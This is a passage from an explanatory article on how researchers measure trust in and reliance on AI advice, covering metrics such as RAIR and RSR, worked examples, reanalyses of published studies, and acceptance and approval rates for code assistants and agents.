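| Person and AI both right | 56 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the person right | 14 | 7 | 1 |
| Only the AI right | 24 | 12 | 18 |
| Person and AI both wrong | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Nadia and Oscar each start with 62 answers that match the AI's and switch to the AI's answer on 19 of the other 38. They have the same agreement and switch fractions, but very different results.

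| | Nadia | Oscar |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | 81% | 81% |
| Switch fraction | 50% | 50% |
| RAIR | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| RSR | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| Accuracy of final answers | 75% | 87% |

Oscar does better than the AI does alone. Nadia does better than she would without the AI, but she would get five more questions right if she copied its answers every time.

Under the traditional view, Nadia overrelied on 13 of the AI's 20 wrong answers and Oscar on 7. Both counts include six questions that Nadia and Oscar had already got wrong before they saw the AI's answer. Without those six, the AI misled Nadia seven times and Oscar once.

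Neither RAIR nor RSR means much alone. Someone who always follows the AI has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and someone who always ignores it has the reverse. A sum of 1, like Nadia's, means the person switches to right advice and wrong advice equally often, which is no better than switching at random. Oscar, whose sum is 1.68, switches to right advice much more often than to wrong advice.

This sum casts doubt on one of Schemmer and colleagues' conclusions. In their experiment, 199 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI that was right on half the reviews they saw. The group that received advice without explanations had a RAIR of 30% and an RSR of 72%. Schemmer and colleagues took the high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But this group accepted right advice 30% of the time and wrong advice 28% of the time, so most of them were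 probably reluctant to switch whether the advice was right or wrong. The group's accuracy was 55.5% before the advice and 53.9% after it.

The two measures also determine whether a person with an AI does better than either would alone. To do better than the AI, the person must keep more right answers than the AI would have spoiled, compared with the right advice they turn down:

RSR × (cases in which only the person was right) > (1 − RAIR) × (cases in which only the AI was right)

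For Oscar, this is 13 > 6, so he beats the AI. Nadia fails, because she kept 7 right answers and turned down 12. Schemmer and colleagues give only this condition, which is enough when the AI is at least as accurate as the person. When the person is more accurate, a second condition matters, that they gain more from switching than they lose:

RAIR × (cases in which only the AI was right) > (1 − RSR) × (cases in which only the person was right)

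Nadia meets this standard because she gained 12 right answers and lost 7. Schemmer and colleagues reserve the term "appropriate reliance" for people who do better with the AI than either they or the AI would alone. By that definition, Oscar's reliance is appropriate and Nadia's is not.

### What researchers report

Many experiments use several of these measures at once. Raees and Papangelis counted them across the 22 experiments in their review:

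| Measure | Experiments |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of final decisions | 16 |
| Overreliance | 13 |
| RAIR | 10 |
| RSR | 9 |
| Underreliance | 8 |
| Agreement fraction | 8 |
| Switch fraction | 8 in the text, 7 in a table |
| Accuracy after initial disagreement | 5 |

The review left out experiments that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching, so the table probably makes the field look more careful than it is. Nine of the 22 experiments also asked participants about their trust.

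Accuracy, the most common measure, depends heavily on what people already know. An expert who ignores all advice can be more accurate than a beginner who uses it perfectly. Some studies, including one by He and colleagues, also reported accuracy after initial disagreement, which covers only the cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's. Accuracy after initial disagreement would be 50% for Nadia and 82% for Oscar.

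Five of the experiments that measured overreliance did not report underreliance. A person who rejects every suggestion never overrelies on one, so a warning that made people reject more of the AI's suggestions, whether or not they were correct, would look like a success.

### Does trust help people rely well?

People who trust an AI more might be better at using it, or they might just accept more of its advice. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 223 dermatologists. Each looked at images of 24 skin lesions and rated each lesion on a slider from 0 ("definitely benign") to 100 ("definitely malignant"). They then saw an AI's rating and could change their own. The researchers told them that the AI was 80% accurate, and made it wrong on 5 of the 24 lesions. The dermatologists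 also filled in a questionnaire about their trust in the AI.

The advice had little effect. Accuracy rose from 63.9% to 64.9%, although copying the AI every time would have raised it to 79%. When participants were initially wrong and the AI was right, they switched to the AI's answer 10% of the time (relative AI reliance, or RAIR). When they were initially right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer 86% of the time (relative self-reliance, or RSR).

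Dermatologists who trusted the AI more accepted more of its correct advice, but also more of its incorrect advice. For each extra point of trust on a five-point scale, RAIR was about 5 percentage points higher and RSR about 7 percentage points lower.

Some of the study's statistics overstate its results. The paper reports that trust explained 24.1% of the variation in RAIR and 21% of the variation in RSR, but these figures appear to be correlations misreported as percentages. The test results printed beside them imply about 6% and 4%. The paper also reports that accuracy improved by 4.5 standard deviations, but its test result implies about 0.2. These errors don't change the direction of the findings.

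The small percentages may understate the connection with trust, because each person's scores come from very few decisions. On average, a dermatologist had about six cases that counted towards RAIR and fewer than three that counted towards RSR.

The results also depend on how the slider was scored. Any answer between 41 and 60 counted as wrong. By this scoring, the dermatologists accepted wrong advice in 14% of the cases where they had been right, and right advice in only 10% of the cases where they had been wrong, which makes them look worse than chance at telling good advice from bad. Suppose a dermatologist moves the slider from 35 to 45 because the AI rates a lesion as malignant. If the lesion is benign, she has gone from right to wrong, and the case counts as accepting bad advice. If it is malignant, she was wrong before and still is, so the case counts as rejecting good advice, even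 though she moved the same distance towards it. The weight of advice doesn't have this problem, and by that measure the dermatologists moved slightly further towards right advice than towards wrong advice.

Schemmer and colleagues found the same pattern among the people who judged hotel reviews, where those who trusted the AI more had a higher RAIR and a lower RSR. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples were also associated with a higher RAIR and a lower RSR. Among the dermatologists, experience had the opposite effect to trust. Those with more years in the job accepted less of both the right and the wrong advice, and they gained about as little accuracy from the AI as their junior colleagues did.

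It makes sense that trust in a whole system would have this double effect. A doctor who thinks highly of her software has a reason to take all of its suggestions more seriously, but she can't tell from her good opinion of it which suggestions are wrong. For that she needs to know something about the case or the kinds of mistakes the software makes.

Whether the extra trust is useful depends on how often the AI is right. The dermatologists' AI was usually right, so following it could correct more of their answers than it could spoil. By a rough calculation from the study's figures, an extra point of trust went with about half a percentage point more accuracy. The AI in the hotel experiment was wrong half the time, so the gains and losses from trusting it more would roughly have cancelled out. With an even less accurate AI, the people who trusted it most would have done worst.

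Neither study shows that trust caused the difference. Participants reported their trust after making their decisions, so some may have trusted the AI more because they had followed it.

### The trouble with judging by results

Under RAIR, RSR and the traditional labels, whether reliance was appropriate depends on whether the advice turned out to be right. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) calls this outcome-graded reliance and argues that it can class sensible choices as inappropriate. Fok and Weld ask whether it was inappropriate to see the best doctor in the world if the treatment happened to fail.

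They also imagine two identical loan applications. An AI predicts that both borrowers will repay, and a bank officer accepts both predictions, but only one borrower repays. Judged by results, the officer relied appropriately on the AI in one case and overrelied on it in the other, although she had no way to tell the applications apart.

Fok and Weld prefer strategy-graded reliance, in which reliance is appropriate if a person follows the AI when it can be expected to do better than they would, and otherwise follows their own judgement. For example, a person who is right 60% of the time and is unsure of an answer should follow an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. Following the AI is still the right choice on the rare occasion when the AI is wrong.

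Someone who knows only an AI's overall record can do no better than to follow it always or never, so they cannot outperform both the AI alone and themselves alone. To do that, they need to know something about the particular case. Fok and Weld give the example of photographers who usually leave their camera on automatic exposure but override it in snow, because they know it tends to get snow wrong. The advice itself can also indicate whether the AI is likely to be right. If an AI almost never raises a false alarm, a doctor can accept its alarms and use her time to check the scans it marks as clear.

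Whether reliance is appropriate also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If missing a clot is ten times as bad as ordering an unnecessary scan, a doctor should order the scan even when the software's flags are right only 20% of the time. Four times out of five there will be no clot, and in those cases a researcher who judged by results would say that the doctor had overrelied on the software.

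Even perfect outcome-graded reliance doesn't guarantee good decisions. Fok and Weld imagine two people, Avery and Blake, who sort images into 1,000 categories with an AI that is right only 10% of the time. Both can always tell when it is right and follow it only then, so their reliance is perfect. On the images the AI gets wrong, Avery is right 80% of the time and Blake 50%, so their overall accuracies are 82% and 55%.

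### Following too much advice, or the wrong advice

Guo and colleagues developed a measure for judging the strategy. They argue that the usual definition of appropriate reliance mixes up two problems. Someone may follow the AI too often or too rarely, or may follow it about as often as they should but in the wrong cases.

To separate the two, Guo and colleagues compare a person with an ideal decision-maker who sees the case details and both the person's and the AI's answers, and chooses between those answers as well as anyone could. The ideal decision-maker's average score is the benchmark. The baseline is the score from always following the person or always following the AI, whichever is better overall. A third score is the best anyone could achieve while following the AI exactly as often as this person did when the person and the AI disagreed.

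reliance loss = (benchmark − best score at the person's rate) / (benchmark − baseline)

discrimination loss = (best score at the person's rate − person's score) / (benchmark − baseline)

An ideal decision-maker who could always tell whether Nadia or the AI was right would get 94 of the 100 questions right, missing only the six that both got wrong. The baseline is the AI's score of 80. The ideal decision-maker would follow the AI in 24 of the 38 disagreements, or 63%. Nadia and Oscar each followed it in 19, or 50%. If all 19 switches had been to right answers, they would each have scored 89.

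| | Nadia | Oscar |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance loss | 5/14 = 0.36 | 5/14 = 0.36 |
| Discrimination loss | 14/14 = 1.00 | 2/14 = 0.14 |

By this definition, both of them underrely on the AI, since they follow it less often than they should. Yet Nadia also accepted half of the wrong advice that could have misled her, which most researchers would call overreliance. Guo and colleagues point out that published studies contain the same apparent contradiction. Human-AI teams often do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that people follow it too little, but researchers trace most of the lost accuracy to people accepting wrong advice.

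Separating the two losses also suggests that urging Nadia to trust the AI more would do very little for her accuracy. If she followed the AI in 63% of disagreements but still chose them at random, her accuracy would rise only from 75% to about 76%. If she still followed it in 50% of them but chose the right cases, her accuracy would rise to 89%.

However, nobody can always tell who is right, and both losses depend on how much a person could have known. Suppose the AI labels its answers "sure" or "unsure", and Oscar has no other way to tell who is right. In the 38 disagreements, 19 of the AI's answers are labelled "sure", and 18 of those are right. The other 19 are labelled "unsure", and 6 of those are right. The best strategy is to follow the AI only when its answer is labelled "sure", which gives 87 right answers. If Oscar did this, he made no mistakes of judgement, so his reliance loss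 and his discrimination loss would both be zero, even though he turned down six correct answers.

In real experiments, the benchmark is hard to estimate because almost every case is different. Guo and colleagues calculated an upper limit by assuming the ideal decision-maker could have known the correct answer to each case, then checked their conclusions with a more cautious method that groups similar cases.

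They used the measure to reanalyse three earlier experiments. In one, Bansal and colleagues (2021) had asked people to answer questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had failed to improve performance because the explanations led people to rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis found that people did follow the AI slightly too often, but that this reduced their performance very little. Following it on the wrong questions reduced their performance far more.

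In Lai and Tan's experiment with hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker could barely improve on always following it. Participants had almost no opportunity to show that they could tell when to reject its advice, so Guo and colleagues consider the experiment poorly suited to studying whether people and AI can do better together.

The third experiment asked people to predict whether defendants would be arrested again. People who answered before seeing the AI's prediction followed it at a rate closer to the ideal than people who saw it immediately, but they were slightly worse at choosing when to follow it. A researcher who measured only how often people followed the AI would have missed the second effect.

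Like the switch fraction, the method requires first answers and doesn't cover compromises or third options. Guo and colleagues also acknowledge that trying to reduce one of the losses will probably affect the other.

### Calibrated trust is not the same as appropriate reliance

Trust is calibrated when it corresponds to how well a system performs. For example, if an AI is right about 80% of the time, someone who believes it is right about that often has calibrated trust in it. Appropriate reliance concerns what people do with individual pieces of advice. Researchers use the two terms loosely, which makes them easy to confuse. Schemmer and colleagues note that earlier papers used "appropriate trust" to describe a behaviour, namely following right advice and rejecting wrong advice. Küper and colleagues describe "proper trust calibration" in much the same way, and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*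 refers to people calibrating their reliance.

People can have calibrated trust and still rely on an AI badly. Nadia might know that the AI is right 80% of the time but not know which of its answers are wrong. The researchers had told the dermatologists how accurate their AI was, but the dermatologists hardly used its advice. They may not have known that their own accuracy on these images was only 64%.

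Knowing an AI's overall accuracy can mislead people, because the AI tends to be right less often when they disagree with it. The AI in Nadia and Oscar's example is right on 80% of all questions but only 63% of disagreements.

People can also rely on an AI appropriately when their trust is badly calibrated. Someone who wrongly believes that an AI never makes mistakes will always follow it, which is the best she can do if the AI is much better than she is and its errors have no pattern. Someone who distrusts an AI too much may still use it well if its answers are easy to check. In Fok and Weld's example, an AI draws a path to the exit of a maze. A person can trace the path and accept it if it never crosses a wall, whether or not they trust the AI.

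Appropriate reliance depends on people's view of themselves as well as their view of the AI. A study by He and colleagues found that people who overestimated their own performance on logic questions relied on the AI less than others did, and so missed out on correct advice. People who underestimated themselves relied on the AI more appropriately and got more questions right than those who judged themselves accurately, perhaps because their doubts made them more willing to accept help from an AI that was right two-thirds of the time.

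## What goes wrong when the three are treated as one

A manager who knew only that Nadia and Oscar both agreed with the AI on 81% of questions might urge both to trust it more, which would do little for Nadia's accuracy. Researchers, companies and auditors can make a similar mistake when they use a measure of trust, reliance or agreement to draw conclusions about one of the other two.

### Do explanations help?

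Researchers often add explanations to AI advice, hoping people will notice when the AI is wrong. To test this, they can ask people how much they trust the AI, count how often people agree with it, or count correct decisions. The result can depend on which measure they choose.

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, showed people photographs of meals and asked whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients. A simulated AI recommended answers, 75% of which were correct. In one half of the study, 65 of the participants saw a list of the ingredients the AI had recognised. In the other half, the same 65 saw four photographs of meals it had classed as similar.

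Participants trusted the AI more when it listed ingredients than when it showed photographs (3.68 compared with 3.44 on a five-point scale). But when its recommendation was wrong, they answered correctly only 48% of the time with the lists, compared with 63% with the photographs. Because the question had two possible answers, they must have agreed with the wrong advice 52% and 37% of the time. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly. A designer who went by trust would have chosen the lists, even though participants caught more of the AI's mistakes with the photographs.

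Trust and accuracy did rise together in another comparison. People who saw explanations of either kind trusted the AI more than people who saw only its recommendation, and they were also more accurate (74% versus 68%). A researcher with only the trust ratings could not have known whether accuracy had also risen.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested "cognitive forcing", or making people stop and think before they accept advice. Participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal. Some saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see them. Cognitive forcing reduced agreement with wrong suggestions from 64% to 48%. Neither trust ratings nor overall accuracy changed significantly, with accuracy at 56% with immediate explanations and 57% with forcing. The averages imply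 that accuracy on the questions the AI got right fell from about 72% to 67%, which would have cancelled out most of the benefit.

On questions where the AI's suggestion was wrong, a control group working without AI answered 49% correctly, compared with 8% for people who saw explanations immediately and 27% for those in the forcing conditions. The wrong suggestions therefore lowered accuracy by 41 percentage points with immediate explanations and by 22 with forcing. By this measure, forcing prevented almost half of the loss in accuracy, although agreement with the wrong suggestions fell by only a quarter.

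The law-test experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed comes from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), in which Bansal and colleagues also had people classify beer and book reviews. Some participants saw the AI's answer and confidence, and others also saw an explanation. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any task. On the beer reviews and law questions, they raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when it was wrong.

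Bansal and colleagues described this as an increase in "blind trust", but they measured accuracy and agreement in a one-step design, and their questionnaire covered usefulness and strategy, not trust. Calling the result "blind trust" suggests that the remedy is to make people trust the AI less. That would do little about the larger problem Guo and colleagues found, which is that people followed the AI on the wrong questions.

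Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 80 people ten law-test questions each, with an AI that was right on six. People who saw only the AI's answer were right 48.5% of the time, and those who also saw an explanation written by a language model were right 72.5% of the time. The second group accepted more of the AI's right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. Trust ratings did not differ significantly between the forms of support, but with only 20 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

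In another of their experiments, 27 people solved visual puzzles. Seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy from 37% to 50%. Seeing an explanation afterwards made people more confident but no more accurate.

| Change | Reported trust | Agreement | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingredient lists instead of similar meals | Higher | Higher when the AI was wrong | No significant difference |
| Cognitive forcing instead of immediate explanations | No significant difference | Lower when the AI was wrong | No significant difference |
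| Model-written explanations of law questions instead of the answer alone | No significant difference | Higher when the AI was right | Higher |

The content of an explanation also matters. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%.

Studies of whether explanations increase trust contradict one another, which may be partly because they use different measures, as in the two studies that Scharowski and colleagues compared. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) notes that some researchers still use agreement with wrong outputs to measure both reliance and trust, and the paper itself uses people's estimates of a system's accuracy as an indirect measure of trust.

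### Asking people whether they rely on AI

The link between trust and reliance is much stronger in some surveys than in experiments, but these surveys measure both with the same questionnaire. Rehman (2026), in *Psychological determinants of trust and reliance on automated decision-support systems*, surveyed 345 people who had used such systems. They rated four statements about trust and three about "reliance intention", the intention to depend on these systems in future. The correlation between the two was 0.71, compared with Patton's average of 0.15 for trust and observed dependence. Rehman concluded that trust helps to turn people's evaluations of a system into reliance, although the survey recorded only what people intended to do.

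Using one questionnaire for both can inflate the correlation, because a habit of ticking high numbers or a wish to look consistent affects both scores. Suppose such habits account for a share v of the variation in both scores. Leaving out random error,

observed correlation = (1 − v) × true correlation + v

If the true correlation were 0.15 and habits accounted for 30% of the variation, the observed correlation would be about 0.41. For the observed correlation to reach 0.71, habits would have to account for about 66% of the variation, so they are probably not the whole explanation.

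The statements may also overlap in meaning, since trust defined as a willingness to be vulnerable is close to an intention to depend on something. Rehman checked for overlap using the ratio of correlations between statements from different scales to correlations between statements from the same scale. A ratio near 1 means that people answer the two scales almost as if they were one. For trust and reliance intention, the ratio was 0.84, just below the paper's limit of 0.85.

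A later survey, Rehman's *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* (2026), asked 342 AI users in South Korea about a system of their choice. It measured "human reliance on AI" with three statements, and the correlation with trust was 0.42. The questionnaire had no reverse-scored statements, so someone who agreed with every statement would have appeared both trusting and reliant.

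The same survey found a correlation of 0.60 between reliance and "trust calibration". However, one of the three statements used to measure calibration was "I rely on the system appropriately", which mentions reliance. The scale also measured only whether people believed their trust was well calibrated, and someone who trusts a system far too much may believe that too. Rehman acknowledges these problems and recommends recording how often people follow right and wrong advice.

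Both surveys passed standard tests for bias from using a single questionnaire, but the tests are lenient. The first survey would have failed only if a single factor had accounted for more than half of the variation in all the answers, and the largest accounted for 32.4%. The test in the second survey allows the other scales together to predict almost 70% of the variation in each scale. A habit in how people answer could therefore inflate a correlation considerably without making a survey fail either test.

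People may not know how their behaviour has changed, either. In *Evolving with AI* (2026), half of the developers surveyed thought AI tools had not changed how often they edited their code. In usage logs, the monthly number of deletions grew by about 102 each month among AI users and by about 8 among non-users. Deleting is only one kind of editing, but a survey alone would have largely missed this difference.

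### What a 95% acceptance rate means

Suppose an insurance office uses an AI to suggest whether to pay or refuse each claim, and staff make the final decision. An auditor finds in the log that staff accept 95% of the suggestions. The AI may be right about that often, with staff checking its work and rejecting the mistakes. Staff may instead be reaching the same decisions on their own, or clicking "accept" without reading the claims.

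Logs can show the same 95% acceptance rate for staff who get very different results. Suppose the AI is right on 950 of 1,000 claims. If staff check every suggestion and reject only the 50 wrong ones, they get all 1,000 claims right. If they instead reject 5% at random, they reject about 47 right suggestions and only two or three wrong ones, so they get about 905 claims right, fewer than if they had accepted everything.

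The auditor would need other data to tell these possibilities apart:

| Data | Staff check an accurate AI | Staff reach the same answers alone | Staff accept without reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers, before seeing the AI's | May often differ | Nearly always match | May often differ |
| Errors planted in the suggestions | Staff catch most | Staff catch most | Staff miss most |
| Time spent on each claim | Long enough to check | Long enough to decide | Too short to read the claim |
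| Decisions by a group without advice | May differ from the advised group's | Much the same as the advised group's | May differ from the advised group's |

First answers and planted errors would usually be enough. But asking for a first answer can itself increase overreliance, as in Spillner and colleagues' experiment, so the auditor could ask for one on only a random sample of claims and randomly withhold the advice on others.

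Planted errors should resemble the AI's real mistakes, and the office needs a way to reverse any that staff accept. It also needs to plant enough errors to estimate how often staff catch them. If staff catch 10 of 20, the true rate could plausibly be from 30% to 70%, but if they catch 50 of 100, the range narrows to 40% to 60%.

Checking time is the easiest of these to collect, but a long time is weak evidence that someone checked carefully, because they may have left the claim open while doing something else. A very short time is more informative, because nobody can read a ten-page claim in four seconds.

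The AI may also be very accurate while staff accept its suggestions without reading them. The office's results would then look good, but staff would catch few of the AI's mistakes if it became less accurate.

### Acceptance rates for code

Software companies collect a similar figure. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) defines the accept rate as the share of suggestions shown that a programmer accepts by pressing the tab key. LeadDev's *The rise* (2025) calls acceptance rate the de facto metric for the effectiveness of coding assistants and questions whether it is fit for purpose.

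Programmers often accept a code completion before deciding whether to keep it. *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?* (2026) tracked 452 accepted completions and found that 13.7% survived intact in the final program, while programmers discarded 62.2%. Writers kept 92.8% of the AI text they inserted. One possible reason for the difference is that faulty code fails visibly when someone runs it, but the two groups also had different tasks and received suggestions of different lengths. The writers' high rate does not show that they kept text without reading it.

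*How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code* (2026) analysed 53,600 developer edits and found that programmers usually either keep accepted code almost whole or remove it completely. Most edits come within 15 minutes. A company would therefore learn much more by checking what code remains after an hour than by counting accepted suggestions.

A low acceptance rate is just as hard to interpret. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's outputs. They often spent time reviewing, testing or changing code before rejecting it, and 75% said they read every line. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025) cites a company where developers accepted about a third of suggestions. A lower rate might mean a worse assistant, more careful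 developers, or an assistant that interrupts more often.

Acceptance may also be partly a habit. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) found that accepted suggestions tended to involve developers and projects with higher past acceptance rates. But some developers may have higher rates because they work on the kind of code that AI writes well.

### Approving what an agent does

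AI agents carry out tasks themselves, and some ask a person to approve each risky step. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approved 97% of these permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval.

A single level of trust in the agent could hardly explain both figures. People may reject a safe plan because they want something else. Most permission requests are probably for routine commands, so even a careful user would approve most of them.

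Anthropic also planted errors in a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

This is much better evidence of unexamined approval than the 97%, because the right answer was clear. But the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic published the results to support replacing most requests with an automated check. The fall from 17% to 5% may also be partly due to which testers reached 50 requests, since those who clicked through quickly would have been more likely to get that far.

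Some approvals are automatic, so the user makes no decision about the particular action. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic study in which new users let the agent act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and more experienced users gave it more autonomy. Growing trust is one possible reason, but the article also mentions more ambitious tasks and improvements to the product. Counting automatic approvals together with manual ones would make the acceptance rate even harder to interpret.

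### Should researchers define trust by behaviour?

Many economists would object to measuring trust with a questionnaire. They use a trust game, in which one player receives, say, £10 and can send any part of it to another player. The experimenter triples the money sent, and the second player decides how much to give back. Economists treat the amount sent as a measure of trust. Sending it costs the player money, unlike ticking a box on a questionnaire, and a pound means the same to every researcher. Raees and Papangelis describe a related idea in AI research, "demonstrated trust", which researchers assess from behaviour such as following or avoiding an AI's advice.

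The game is informative largely because it removes many reasons other than trust for depending on someone. The first player is not short of time, and no employer has ordered her to send the money. Even so, she may send £5 out of generosity, without expecting anything back, or keep everything out of caution, even though she thinks the other player is probably honest.

Decisions about AI advice usually have many more such causes. Dr Brandt relied on the software because he had no alternative, and if researchers call that trust, they need another word for his low opinion of the software. Even if researchers define trust by behaviour, agreement is not a good measure of it, because they would still have to show that the person's decision depended on the advice.

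Raees and Papangelis argue that trust measurements do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately. A trust score also has no obvious practical meaning. If average trust falls from 3.9 to 3.7, a hospital still does not know how many wrong AI diagnoses its doctors will accept.

These are good reasons not to use trust scores in place of performance measures, but the scores may still help predict whether people check an AI's work. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, people with higher trust were more likely to follow the AI's recommendations, while those with lower trust were more likely to use the underlying evidence. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". The correlation between trust and use of the AI's explanations was only 0.26, and Patton's small set of monitoring studies gave mixed results, so the scores are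 at best a rough guide.

Trust may also help to predict whether people adopt a system when they have a choice. In Patton's truck experiment, students who never turned on the alert trusted it less than the others. A company might survey its staff before introducing a tool to find out who is likely to avoid it and who may need encouragement to check its advice. The company would still have to measure what staff did with that advice.

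### What a study should report

Raees and Papangelis call for researchers to agree on objective measures so that they can compare their results. A study of AI advice would be much easier to interpret if it reported:

- **Trust:** the definition, the exact questions, when participants answered them, and whether they concerned the whole system or a particular piece of advice.
- **Design:** whether people answered before seeing the advice, and how often their first answers matched it. A one-step study needs a group without advice.
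- **Reliance:** the switch fraction or weight of advice, with any self-reported reliance labelled as such.
- **Correctness:** responses to right and wrong advice separately, for example with RAIR and RSR, and the accuracy of the person alone, the AI alone and the two together.
- **Checking:** time spent, information requested or planted errors caught.
- **Acceptance:** what counts as accepting, how much of the accepted work people later changed or removed, and how many approvals were automatic.
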